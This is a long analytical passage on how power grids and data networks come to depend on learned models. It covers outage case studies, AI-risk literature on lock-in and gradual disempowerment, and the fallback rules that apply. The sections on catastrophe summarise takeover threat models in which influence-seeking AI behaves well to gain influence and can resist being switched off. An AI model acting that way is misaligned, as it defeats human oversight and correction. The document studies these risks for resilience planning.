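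Plant owners use AEMO's forecasts of prices and reserves to decide when to run and how to ration fuel. AEMO could not enter all its orders far enough ahead for the forecasts to reflect them, so the forecasts became less useful and owners' offers got worse. AEMO then had to give more orders, which added to its manual work. Shortly after 2 p.m. on 15 June, it suspended the market in every region.

During the suspension, prices came from a schedule published in advance, but AEMO still had to dispatch plants. It set up a team that planned each day's output a day ahead and phoned the owners of plants that were short of fuel. Staff still used the dispatch program to carry out the plan, and at first it overrode them by calling on the plants they were trying to hold back whenever a line was overloaded or reserves were short. They got around this with a function meant for plants that have stopped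 following instructions, which makes the program take a plant's current output as given and arrange everything else around it.

Nobody lost power involuntarily, but the safety margins were thin. Early on 13 June, Queensland had a shortage of reserves, which had not been forecast. AEMO ordered 938 MW of extra capacity between 6:00 and 7:30, but many of the plants did not start raising their output until about 6:55. Meanwhile, the flow on the lines from New South Wales exceeded its secure limit by up to 387 MW for about an hour, and the loss of one large generator could have caused a voltage collapse. On 17 June, frequency fell when automatic generation control had as little as 58 MW available instead of the usual minimum of 220 MW. AEMO's early analysis suggests that the fall would have been much larger without the automatic response of individual generators and other equipment.

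AEMO took longer to return the market to normal than it had taken to decide on the suspension. It first ran the usual market calculation for 24 hours without using its prices, then let it set prices again from early on 23 June, and monitored the results for more than a day before lifting the suspension on the afternoon of 24 June. Despite this caution, the software wrongly published a price of zero for the services that keep frequency steady. The error occurred while the suspension was formally in force but prices came from the normal calculation, which is a rare combination. AEMO worried that suppliers might withdraw those services if the prices weren't corrected, and it corrected them within hours.

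A team of people ran a large part of dispatch for about ten days, with help from the software. This took 483 notices to plant owners and included one hour of real danger. The team kept the power on but, as one would expect, failed at the calculations the software normally did every five minutes. AEMO's procedures suggest suspending the market once manual instructions affect 20% of a region's demand, so AEMO did not expect people to replace the software at full scale.

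### Facebook, Amazon and Cloudflare

Large networks lose service to users faster than grids do, because software controls almost every part of them, including the tools for repair.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a command during routine maintenance to check the available capacity of the network that joins its data centres. The command accidentally disconnected the entire network, and a faulty audit program failed to block it. Facebook's smaller sites around the world answer queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. Engineers had designed each site to withdraw its BGP routes if it couldn't reach the data centres, so that users would go to a healthy site instead. All the sites lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their routes, and Facebook was unreachable for about six hours.

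The withdrawal rule is sensible when one site is faulty but disastrous when every site follows it at once. According to the company's account, the withdrawals also disabled many internal repair tools, which needed DNS, and the backup network for reaching equipment remotely was down too. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. Once the links were back, they restored services gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic could have caused new crashes and power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at some sites. The company credits this part of the recovery to regular drills in which it takes a data centre or a whole region offline, though it had never held a drill for losing the entire backbone.

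Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in a program that updates DNS records for a large database service in Virginia. Several copies of the program run side by side as a safeguard. One copy ran late and installed an outdated set of records, which another copy then deleted during cleanup. This left the database without an address, and none of the copies could repair the damage. Engineers restored the records by hand in a little over two and a half hours.

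Other Amazon services had failed because they needed the database, and some did not recover by themselves. The program that manages Amazon's rental servers tried to renew contact with a huge number of machines at once, but each attempt timed out and it had to start over. By Amazon's account, engineers had no established procedure for this. They reduced the flow of new work and restarted selected parts of the system. Customers could not start new servers normally until the early afternoon, about 14 hours after the first fault. Amazon also switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix it. Its network kept working without that automation, so people or simpler tools could handle this particular task for a while.

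Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is the only case here that involved a learned model. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and one of its models estimates whether each request comes from a person or a program. The model reads a file listing the features of a request it should consider, which Cloudflare updates every few minutes. After a database change, duplicate entries pushed the file past the limit of 200 features. The conventional program that loads the file crashed, and the handling of ordinary traffic failed with it.

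Engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. The database change had reached only some machines, so good and bad files alternated. About three hours after the errors began, having spent most of that time finding the cause, Cloudflare stopped producing new files, restored an earlier one and restarted the traffic program. Most traffic then flowed again, but the remaining problems took until the evening to clear.

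An older version of Cloudflare's software, which some customers were using, kept carrying traffic without the model but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites whose rules used that score to block suspected bots therefore turned away many real visitors.

### Old equipment, spare capacity or practised staff?

The cases compare as follows.

| Event | What stopped working | What people did instead | How long it took | What helped or hindered most |
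|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Alarms | Nothing, because they didn't know | Cascade after 112 minutes | No warning that the alarms had failed |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Central control of substations | Closed breakers on site | 3 to 6 hours | Equipment that worked by hand, and crews to use it |
| Australia, 2022 | Plants' offers to the dispatch program | Ordered plants to run | About 10 days | Emergency reserves and cooperation, but too many conflicts to resolve |
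| Facebook, 2021 | Backbone network and routes | Repaired equipment on site | About 6 hours | Repair tools that needed the failed network; drills |
| Amazon, 2025 | DNS automation | Repaired records by hand | 2.5 hours, then about 11 more for servers | No procedure for restarting the servers |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Traffic handling | Reloaded an earlier file | About 3 hours for most traffic | Slow diagnosis; an earlier file that worked |

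Old equipment helped most clearly in Ukraine, where crews could operate the breakers without the compromised computers. A backup is much less useful if it shares a fault with the main system. FirstEnergy's second server took over the alarm program in its stalled state, and Facebook's remote access failed because it depended on the network it was meant to repair.

Spare capacity mattered most in Australia. On the evening of 15 June, AEMO had 540 MW of emergency reserve available, and it kept hydroelectric pumps running so that it could stop them quickly if supply ran short. When capacity ran short at dawn on 13 June, even prompt orders came too late to keep the grid secure. An operator that had already given up its spare capacity would reach that point sooner.

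The evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. Facebook's drills helped with the restart even though they had not covered the failure itself. This supports Bainbridge's view that training for unknown faults has to teach general strategies. Operators at FirstEnergy could have seen the danger shortly after 15:05 if they had routinely run the security check by hand. But practice would not have fixed AEMO's price calculations, because a few people, however well trained, cannot settle conflicts in half of all five-minute intervals.

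In two of the six cases, staff lost more time misunderstanding the failure than repairing it. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know they had a problem, and Cloudflare's engineers were looking for an attacker. A fallback doesn't help until someone decides to switch to it, and recognizing the need to switch could be harder with learned models. An alert operator might question why a frozen alarm program has gone silent, but a faulty forecasting model may keep returning plausible numbers.

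Six failures that are well known because they went badly, or nearly did, can't show how often each factor matters. The hundreds of uneventful failures in NERC's count are a better guide to what usually happens.

### Has anyone withdrawn a learned model on purpose?

A sudden failure is harder to handle than a planned removal in some ways and easier in others. Planners can choose a quiet week, train staff beforehand and run the replacement in parallel, as AEMO did when it brought its market back. But people can put up with a great deal when they know the software will return, and FirstEnergy's neighbours, Facebook's engineers and AEMO's day-ahead team were all working towards a return to normal operation. After a permanent removal, the fallback has to be good enough for every day of the year.

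No operator in these events deliberately withdrew a learned model, and no language-model agent was running a grid or a network. ERCOT, CAISO and NESO have not described such a withdrawal in their accounts of their tools either. PJM gave up several learned models, but before any daily task relied on them. The nearest examples involve conventional software. Amazon disabled its DNS automation worldwide, and the British operator went back to managing batteries without its new platform over Christmas 2023. Both operators acted after finding a fault and intended to switch the software back on.

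Operators have little reason to announce that they have retired a forecasting model, so some may have done so without a public record. Until one publishes what it lost and how long the change took, estimates of the effects of removing an established learned model from dispatch or routing must rely on reasoning and on failures of other software.

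## Could this dependence lead to catastrophe without anyone intending harm?

Several writers on AI risk worry that people could want to be rid of a system but be unable to do without it, whereas in most past outages, operators wanted their software back. This could happen in grids and networks if operators came to depend on learned models that turned out to have a serious fault or a tendency nobody wanted. Removing the models would cut off power or communications for many people, so the operators would keep them, and the harm would continue or grow.

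Nobody in this chain means any harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by their causes, describes a similar pattern called gradual loss of control. Small disruptions accumulate and weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

### What would have to happen

| Step | What it requires | Evidence so far |
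|---|---|---|
| Operators depend on learned models | The models do essential work, and the old method has decayed | Learned forecasts are common, but no public account shows a learned model dispatching a large grid by itself |
| A serious fault or unwanted tendency appears | Tests miss it, and it affects many operators or a very large one | Learned weather models share errors and underestimate record extremes |
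| Removal would cut off many people | No replacement is fast enough, and the spare capacity is gone | Conventional software has used up spare capacity on some networks, yet Google's test of its fallback interrupted no traffic |
| Operators keep the system | Removal looks worse than the fault | In 2003, FirstEnergy's staff decided against restarting their faulty alarm system because the grid was too precarious |
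| Harm continues or grows | Staff can't contain the fault while the system runs | No known case in a grid or network |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that evidence for one step doesn't carry over to the rest. Nobody has measured the odds of these steps, but as an illustration, if each had an even chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The steps can also share a cause. An operator that stops practising without the model depends on it more, is slower to notice its faults and pays more to remove it. If this neglect had an even chance of occurring and always led to the first three steps, and the last two kept their even odds, the figure would rise to about 13% (0.5³).

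An operator with a flawed model can often keep it and limit the damage, for example by capping how far it may move each power plant or by holding more reserve. If the flaw causes 2 million a year in expected harm, and a safety check that costs 0.5 million a year prevents three quarters of it, the total cost falls to 1 million a year. The harm can grow only if such measures don't catch the fault, most likely because nobody has identified it. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when identical AI agents all make the same mistake, their answers look like genuine agreement.

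The decision also depends on how far ahead the operator looks. The flawed dispatcher that would cost 16 million to remove in its sixth year was worth keeping over a five-year horizon. An operator that looks 20 years ahead counts 40 million of harm and removes the dispatcher. But if the removal cost rises by 2 million a year, it will reach 40 million in another 12 years, and even this operator will no longer gain by removing the dispatcher.

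### When power and communications fail together

Routers, phone masts and data centres need electricity. Grid control rooms need communications to collect measurements, send instructions and talk to power plants, so a failure in either system can spread to the other. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from a shared weakness, which makes several services fail under the same conditions even if none of them depends on another. A grid operator and a telecom company that use the same language model could have such a weakness.

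Sienicki and Sienicki cite work by Buldyrev and colleagues from 2010, which showed that in certain mathematical models, two networks that depend on each other are more vulnerable than either would be alone. A simple calculation shows why. Say a storm disables 10 substations, and each lost substation cuts power to communication equipment that other substations need, which disables k more on average. The total is

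10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10/(1 − k)

The region loses 20 substations if k = 0.5, 50 if k = 0.8, and 100 if k = 0.9. If k reaches 1, the failure spreads until no substation is still working.

In the first hours of a real blackout, k is probably low. A substation that loses its data link usually keeps carrying power because its breakers stay in position, and generators' governors work without an outside signal. Communication sites often have batteries or generators, and many grid operators have private communication lines. The coupling becomes more dangerous as the batteries run down. Engineers must restart power plants and reconnect lines in a careful order, which is much harder if they can't reach each other. So the coupling is more likely to prolong a blackout than to start one.

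Learned models can tighten this coupling. A control-room agent that runs on a supplier's computers needs power at the supplier's data centre and a working connection to it. A wide blackout could cut off the agent just as operators receive a surge of alarms. A model running on the control room's own computers would keep working if they had a backup generator.

The coupling can also make removal harder to approve. A telecom company might accept losing some traffic while it replaces a learned router, but not if that traffic includes a grid operator's measurements. Giving the measurements priority would largely solve the problem, provided the company knows which traffic carries them.

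### How competition could entrench AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI with electricity in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under the heading "Irreversible Entanglement", they write that AI may become like power grids, "which cannot be shut off without immense costs". They argue that companies that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do. AI then sets a pace that people can match only by using more AI, and they lose the skills they would need to take back control. Switching AI off becomes harder and harder, although every decision along the way saved time or money. The passage is a short argument about the whole economy and includes no measurements of how fast this happens.

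Critch (2021) tells the story in more detail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that automates management, and competitors have to follow. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and supply people with cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too "intertwined with our basic needs" to stop. In one version, officials try to shut the companies down but find that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

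Critch mainly argues that no single company or AI system drives this process. He compares it to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. Shutting down one company would leave the competitive pressure in place, and another company would take over its role.

Competition alone doesn't explain why the companies' goals go wrong, since a company whose software served people well could be just as automated and efficient. Critch explains it by assuming that the software's real goals lie in parameters that nobody can read. The competitive pressure is also weaker in electricity dispatch than in his story. A system operator is usually the only one in its region, so if it adopts AI slowly, it may waste money but won't lose customers to a rival. Cloud companies and battery traders do compete, so the argument fits them better.

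### Correlated failures and systems that seek influence

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow and a sudden way of losing control. In the slow version, AI becomes extremely good at improving whatever people can measure, at the expense of what they want. Police, for instance, might lower the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. On a grid, the obvious measures are cost and average minutes of lost supply. A model trained on ten mild years could improve both by reducing the safety margin for a rare storm, and nobody would see the problem until the storm came. Christiano expects people to correct such measures for a while, until the whole system becomes too complex for them to understand.

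In the sudden version, training produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because good behavior gains them influence. Society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then disrupts a few systems, and their failures push others into conditions unlike their training data, so those fail too. Christiano doubts that people could withstand such failures without a large effort to depend less on fragile machines, "which might itself be very expensive".

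Ordinary forecasting models could fail at the same time in record cold without seeking influence. Christiano's scenario differs from a normal accident because the influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't remove them. A demand forecaster or a learned router like DOTE is a poor candidate for such a system because it only returns numbers for a fixed task. A language-model agent that can operate control-room software is a more plausible candidate. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking.

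In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a society that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said the society couldn't reverse this because it would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI systems could stop it from trying. An operator whose fallback has decayed has the first problem but not the second, as long as its models can't resist being switched off.

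### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles, people lose bargaining power, and their votes and consumer choices may count for less too. The paper compares this to states that live off oil revenue, need little tax from their citizens and so can ignore them. It describes a milder outcome in which people live comfortably but decide very little, and a worse one in which they can't secure food, energy or land.

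Automating electricity dispatch and network engineering would add little to the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, unless much of the economy were automated too. They report that labour receives around 60% of US economic output, but dispatchers and network engineers are a tiny part of the workforce. The public influences a grid mainly through elections, regulators and its own spending, all of which would still exist if software did every dispatcher's job.

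Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, and this part of their argument applies directly to electricity dispatch. A student who thinks software will run control rooms in ten years has little reason to train as a dispatcher. A grid operator could then run short of dispatchers before the software is good enough to replace them, and would have to adopt it anyway.

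### Is dependence already loss of control?

The comparison with power grids also supports an objection, because modern societies can't switch off their grids but haven't lost control of them. Governments decide which plants to allow, regulators set rules and prices, and engineers replace old equipment while the rest keeps running. A society can depend on electricity and still change almost everything about how it is made and delivered.

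Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone doesn't amount to loss of control, since people may still be able to revise the arrangement or replace the system. They also call an off switch a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. But an organisation can have the legal right and physical access needed to switch a system off and still have no workable alternative to it. They think this is avoidable, because independent fallback systems, experienced staff and tested changeover procedures all make interruption less disruptive. They argue conceptually and assign no probability to any outcome.

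The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that dependence proves lost control, but it is weaker against the claim that learned models could be harder to replace than other parts of a grid. An engineer can order a new transformer to a known specification, but she may have no full specification for a learned model, because other programs and people have adapted to its undocumented errors.

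### Replacing one region at a time

Operators can usually remove a model in stages. Suppose ten neighbouring grid areas use the same flawed model, and each needs 400 MW of extra reserve for six months while it changes over. Changing all ten at once would take 4,000 MW, which the region may not have, but changing them one at a time would take only 400 MW, which each area could pass on to the next if the power lines allow it. The same specialists could also move from area to area, learning from each changeover.

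The drawback is that the whole change now takes five years. If the flaw has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster while all ten areas use the model, and each replacement removes a tenth of that original risk, the total risk over the five years is about 5.5%. It would be about 10% if the region did nothing, and about 1% if it could change everything in six months.

Operators can replace these systems gradually, which is a strong argument against the claim that removing them must cause a widespread blackout. Mixing routing methods during the change can congest a data network, but neighbouring grid operators already run different software side by side. The argument fails if there is no time for gradual replacement, for instance because a supplier withdraws the model from every customer on the same day, or if the replacement has the same flaw as the original.

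### Would a serious fault bring regulation?

Governments react to blackouts. After the 2003 blackout, the United States made its voluntary reliability standards mandatory. A large blackout caused by a learned model would probably lead to new rules long before society lost control of anything.

Christiano replies that if people deal well with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to prepare for a catastrophe. Faults that cause no blackout are also easy to ignore. A model that raises costs by 2%, or slowly reduces the safety margin, gives politicians little reason to act.

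The other writers doubt that governments would stand firm. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence policy. In one of Critch's stories, countries with strict rules either relax them or lose importance as business moves elsewhere. Data centres can move abroad but power grids can't, so this pressure is weaker on grids. A harder problem is that a regulator can order an operator to remove a model but can't quickly supply the missing staff and power plants. Regulation that arrives after a fault helps most if removing the model is still practical by then.

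### Jedlička's case against smooth decline

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios from a social science perspective. One is from the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and the other is from a paper by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. In his reading, the scenarios include only feedback loops that make the danger worse.

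Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, fight over it and organise. He points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different institutions. The European Union regulates more strictly and protects workers better than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over AI and public debate. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment is therefore less likely than a range of outcomes. He uses "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change its course.

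Jedlička does not argue that this makes the future safe. Some possible futures may still end in disempowerment, and a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Events could also follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He includes lock-in among the forces he describes, and expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it.

Jedlička's charge that the scenarios leave out restraining forces is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They consider whether governments could restrain the economy, but argue that this may just move the problem, because a state that supports people who no longer earn wages gains power over them. Christiano and Critch, whose scenarios he does not analyse, both describe failed attempts to stop the process. The disagreement is over whether resistance would work, which historical analogies can't settle.

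For grids and networks, Jedlička's point about uneven adoption is the more useful one. If some operators keep their solvers and trained staff, others can learn from them or borrow their methods. Public resistance is less likely to help early on, because few people notice a new demand-forecasting system the way they notice losing a job to AI. Opposition might begin only after a blackout, when removal is already expensive.

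### Blackout, lock-in or loss of human control

Dependence in these two fields could cause a large blackout on its own. A shared forecasting error during extreme cold might leave a whole region short of power, and operators without a working fallback might fail to contain the shortage. The blackout would probably last hours or days, because a software fault normally leaves equipment intact and automatic protection disconnects most of it before it burns out. A blackout lasting many weeks would need another cause, such as damage to large transformers, which Hendrycks and colleagues say can take years to replace. Even a few days without power in winter can kill many people, but it would not end civilisation.

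Of the possible outcomes, dependence best explains a **lasting inability to correct a poor system**. An operator that has lost its old method, trained staff and spare capacity could be stuck for years with a model that everyone knows is bad. Customers would pay too much and lose power too often. Dependence alone could cause this, though the operator would have to neglect its fallback for a long time.

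Permanent dependence seems less likely. A national government may be able to afford a removal that would bankrupt one operator, since it can pay for new plants and training. Other countries may still have the necessary skills. A country could be stuck for a decade or more if its operators all made the same choices, but permanent lock-in would require the alternatives to disappear almost everywhere.

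Dependence in dispatch and routing could not by itself cause a loss of human control over society. That would take similar dependence across the economy and government, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, or AI systems that pursue their own ends and can resist correction, as Christiano describes. Dependence in these two systems could still make such a loss harder to reverse, because cutting power or data links is one way to stop a dangerous AI system elsewhere. If the grid's models ran in the same data centre as that AI system, cutting power to the centre might endanger the grid. An operator can avoid this by running its models somewhere else, and a person at the site could still open the breaker by hand.

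## How can the way back be kept open, and what do the rules require?

An operator can act in advance to reduce every part of the cost of removing a learned model. Most of these precautions are fairly cheap, but keeping spare capacity is expensive. Regulators require few of them. Most of the binding rules predate the use of learned models in control rooms, and they deal with the loss of a building or a shortage of trained people.

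### A solver in the background

In shadow operation, a solver computes a schedule for every interval, but the operator sends out the learned model's schedule. This mainly lowers the data and software costs of returning to the solver, because engineers must keep its line limits and list of possible failures up to date for it to run. It also makes the return less risky, since staff can compare the two schedules for months beforehand. The operator pays for computers, perhaps a licence, and a few engineers who know the program. Britain's NESO does something similar, but only while it moves to its new optimiser.

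A solver can look better running in the background than it would if it controlled dispatch, because it starts each interval from the plant outputs set by the model. In the two-plant example, suppose plant B can raise its output by only 20 MW in five minutes, and demand is about to jump from 300 to 330 MW. The model predicts the jump and shifts 10 MW from A to B beforehand, so A produces 190 MW and B 110 MW. When demand rises, A increases to its limit of 200 MW and B to 130 MW, which meets the demand.

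Suppose the solver plans only for the current interval. In the background it also starts with plant B at 110 MW, so its log shows that it could have met the demand. If it had been running dispatch, B would have started at 100 MW and reached only 120 MW, leaving the city 10 MW short. The log is also misleading if the solver takes its demand figure from a learned forecaster, because a bad forecast then makes both schedules wrong. Engineers can find such problems only by letting the solver run by itself, first on recorded days and then on the live grid for an hour or two.

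### Practice without the model

An operator can switch the model off at planned times and let the solver or people do the work. These shutdowns lower the staff cost of a later removal and show which procedures are out of date. They can also reveal programs that use the model's output without the model owners' knowledge, because some of those programs will stop working.

Regular drills without a learned model are cheap. A model that saves 3 million a year saves about 340 an hour, so switching it off for two hours a month loses around 8,000 a year. Grid operators already have to practise running from a backup control centre, and Facebook takes whole data centres offline for practice. No grid operator seems to have publicly described regular drills without a learned model.

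Drills often miss problems because they are too easy. In the network with two 10 Gb/s links, engineers who switch off traffic engineering at 3 a.m., when traffic is 9 Gb/s, lose nothing and conclude that the fallback works. At the evening peak of 18 Gb/s, it would lose 8 Gb/s. They could instead replay the busiest hour in a simulation, much as Google's engineers did with a day of B4's traffic, and then hold live drills at increasing loads, stopping before users lose service. Grid drills have the same problem. If 100 hours a year are difficult, a two-hour drill at a random time has about a 1% chance of hitting one of them, and the chance is even lower in practice because a sensible manager will pick a calm day.

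Operators can use a simulator to rehearse days that are too dangerous for a live drill. This maintains their skill at working without the model, which reduces staff costs and the risk of a changeover. The main expense is working time. An earlier NERC standard required at least 32 hours of emergency training a year for each system operator. For a control room with 60 operators, that is 1,920 hours a year, or about one full-time job, not counting the cost of instructors and the simulator.

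This training does little good if the simulated control room still shows the model's forecast. Instructors also tend to announce what has failed, whereas in past outages staff lost much of their time working out that something was wrong. A better exercise would start with a plausible forecast that is 300 MW too low and leave the trainees to notice the error.

### Spare capacity and smaller moves

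Practice can't replace missing capacity. An operator that reserves headroom for its fallback loses less service during a removal and has less capacity to buy. In the two-link network at 18 Gb/s, covering all the traffic requires adding 8 Gb/s to the shorter link. If 6 Gb/s of the traffic is copies that can wait until night, adding 2 Gb/s is enough. LinkedIn can delay traffic this way on its network because it marks traffic by priority. The Texas grid can similarly reduce demand in an emergency by cutting off large customers who have agreed to it.

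Headroom tends to disappear because it looks idle. If urgent traffic grows by another 2 Gb/s, it fills the extra capacity, even though nobody decided to give up the fallback. A written minimum helps if only the person responsible for the fallback can lower it. The headroom also has to be in the right place, since another 100 MW at plant A doesn't help the city when the line from A is full.

Some learned models use headroom in a way that is easy to reverse. *AI for the Grid*, from the US policy research institute CSIS, describes models that estimate how much power a line can carry in the current weather. Operators have traditionally used fixed, cautious limits, but a line can safely carry more when wind cools it. If a model raises the limit on plant A's line from 200 to 230 MW on a windy day, the city saves 30 × 30 = 900 an hour. Switching the model off loses that saving but leaves nobody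 short of power, because the operator needs plant B's full 100 MW on calm days anyway. Removing the model becomes harder if planners start to count on the higher limit when they decide which plants to keep.

An operator can also limit how far a model may change a plant's output or a traffic split at each step. This limits the harm a faulty model does before it is removed more than it makes the model easier to remove. In RAND's simulation, limiting players to small moves steadied the grid. ERCOT's dispatch program already limits changes in each plant's output, though for physical reasons rather than as a check on a model.

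A cap on how far the model can shift output at each step slows the response when the grid needs a large change. If a 70 MW plant fails and the model may shift the remaining plants by only 5 MW in total every five minutes, replacing the lost power takes 14 steps, or 70 minutes. Operators would therefore want an exception for emergencies, but a faulty model might trigger it when there is no emergency. The cap also does little against a slow error, because 5 MW every five minutes adds up to 60 MW in an hour. To limit that, the operator needs a second cap on the total drift from a schedule that the model didn't produce.

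### Suppliers, lists and exit plans

A contract with a second supplier lowers the cost of data and software and shortens the time the operator goes without a model if the first supplier withdraws its own. The operator pays for a second licence and for connecting and testing the second product.

A second supplier is little help if it depends on the same things as the first. Control-room agents from two different companies may use the same underlying language model. Suppose each product has a 5% chance of being withdrawn in a given year. If the withdrawals are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If two in five withdrawals affect both products, for instance because they share a language model that is withdrawn, the chance is at least 2%, eight times as high.

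Listing everything that uses a model's output also reduces the software cost and protects the operator from surprises during the change. Registering the programs that read the output, as Sculley and colleagues recommend, produces much of this list. People who use the output are harder to track. For example, no access log will show that maintenance planners copy a forecast into a spreadsheet, and the planners won't notice a ten-minute interruption, so someone has to ask them.

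An exit plan sets out what would replace the model, who would do the work, how long it would take and what it would cost. An operator that prices the plan before signing the contract can still bargain for several months' notice, a copy of its own data, and the right to run the last version of the model on its own computers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to have documented and tested exit plans for outside computer services that support critical functions.

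The most common weakness of an exit plan is that it is out of date. Removing the flawed dispatcher in its sixth year costs 16 million, but a plan written when it was bought would still list 4 million, so the operator needs to update the estimate every year.

### Backup centres and operator training

No mandatory rule described here requires an operator to show that it can work without a particular learned model. Two North American standards come fairly close. One of them, NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, requires grid operators to be able to keep operating if they lose their main control centre. Backup control must be fully working within two hours, and operators must test it for at least two continuous hours every year. The main and backup functions must not depend on each other. FERC has approved the standard, so NERC can enforce it in the United States.

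An operator could satisfy all of this with the same learned model in both centres. The two copies would not depend on each other, but they would share every flaw, and if both ran on one supplier's computers, an outage there would stop both. The standard encourages this arrangement because it requires operators to keep the backup consistent with the main centre, and installing the same software is the easiest way to do that. The yearly test would then show only that staff can work in another building with the model still running.

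The standard also allows operators up to six months to submit a plan for restoring their main or backup functions if they expect to be without either for more than six months.

The second standard, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, requires operators to list the tasks their control-room staff perform in real time and to review the list each year. They must verify "at least once" that each person can do their assigned tasks, and check again within six months if a task changes. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) gave the standard legal force in the United States.

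The list describes the work as staff do it today. If an agent takes over reading alarms, an operator may change the task from interpreting alarms to checking the agent's summary. Staff then only have to show that they can check the summary. The operator could keep the old task on the list and train for it, but the standard doesn't require this.

Simulator training is compulsory only for organisations responsible for the most critical limits, whose breach could lead to cascading failures. The current standard has no minimum number of training hours; the earlier requirement was 32. The requirements for support staff are even weaker. Under NERC's definitions, this category includes many of the people who coordinate outages, which is work that CAISO's agents help with. Operators have to teach support staff how their jobs affect the control room, but do not have to verify that they can do those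 jobs.

### Guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes closest to requiring a way back, but it is voluntary. The US and Australian cyber agencies issued the guidance jointly with seven other agencies. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a grid's control systems.

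The agencies recommend that every process that uses AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before they switch back, and their emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace it. They should also keep an inventory of AI components and the other components that rely on them. The agencies want contracts to give operators control over when AI features are switched off, and they advise asking whether a product works without a constant connection to the supplier.

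Suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would give operators some time to prepare, unlike a sudden withdrawal. CISA and its partners also warn that staff may lose manual skills, and advise training them to check AI output against other sources, such as separate sensors. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this kind of equipment.

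An operator that followed all of this could work without its models, at least briefly. The guidance sets no minimum for how long the fallback must last, how much load it must carry or how often staff must practise. A manual method that keeps a grid stable for ten minutes on a mild afternoon would fit the wording about as well as one that lasts through a winter storm. The guidance also does not specify who should pay for spare capacity, the largest expense in many removals.

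### European law and telecom rules

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the operation of electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers must design such systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. They do not ensure that anyone can do the system's work after it is stopped. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but lets the supplier decide whether to use them.

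The Act's high-risk rules may also not cover the models that matter most here. One of its recitals describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, a model that warns of an overheating transformer could be high-risk, while a model that calculates the dispatch might not be, because the grid needs the dispatch to function. Courts and regulators have yet to settle such cases.

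The European Commission's older rules for operating transmission grids address the problem more directly. They require each operator to have a plan for the loss of its critical tools and to review that plan every year. If an operator counts a learned model among those tools, it must plan for the model's loss, but the plan could simply be to restart the model or load another copy.

Telecom rules deal mostly with cables, power and attacks. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission makes companies that carry emergency calls certify each year what they have done about separate circuits, backup power and network monitoring. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires backups and disaster recovery. British regulations of 2022 require network providers to take appropriate measures so that they could, if necessary, run their networks without relying on people, equipment or stored data outside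 the country.

That British rule shows that a regulator can require a company to be able to operate without something it normally uses. But the rule concerns the equipment's location, so a carrier that couldn't route its traffic without a learned model could comply by running the model in London. None of these telecom provisions specifically addresses the loss of a program that splits traffic or repairs faults, and none sets a minimum amount of traffic that a network must carry on shortest-path routing.

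### New York and Connecticut start by asking

Regulators can't judge how hard a model would be to remove if they don't know it exists. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, the reports will cover which types of AI utilities use and how, and the commission will use them to decide what rules it needs. Utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which put the deadline in mid-November. None appears to be public yet.

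Utilities own the local wires, but the order does not cover the New York Independent System Operator, a separate organisation under federal oversight that dispatches the state's power plants. The reports could still show how many utilities have acquired learned models through software updates. A column listing what else uses each model's output would be the most useful addition for planning removal.

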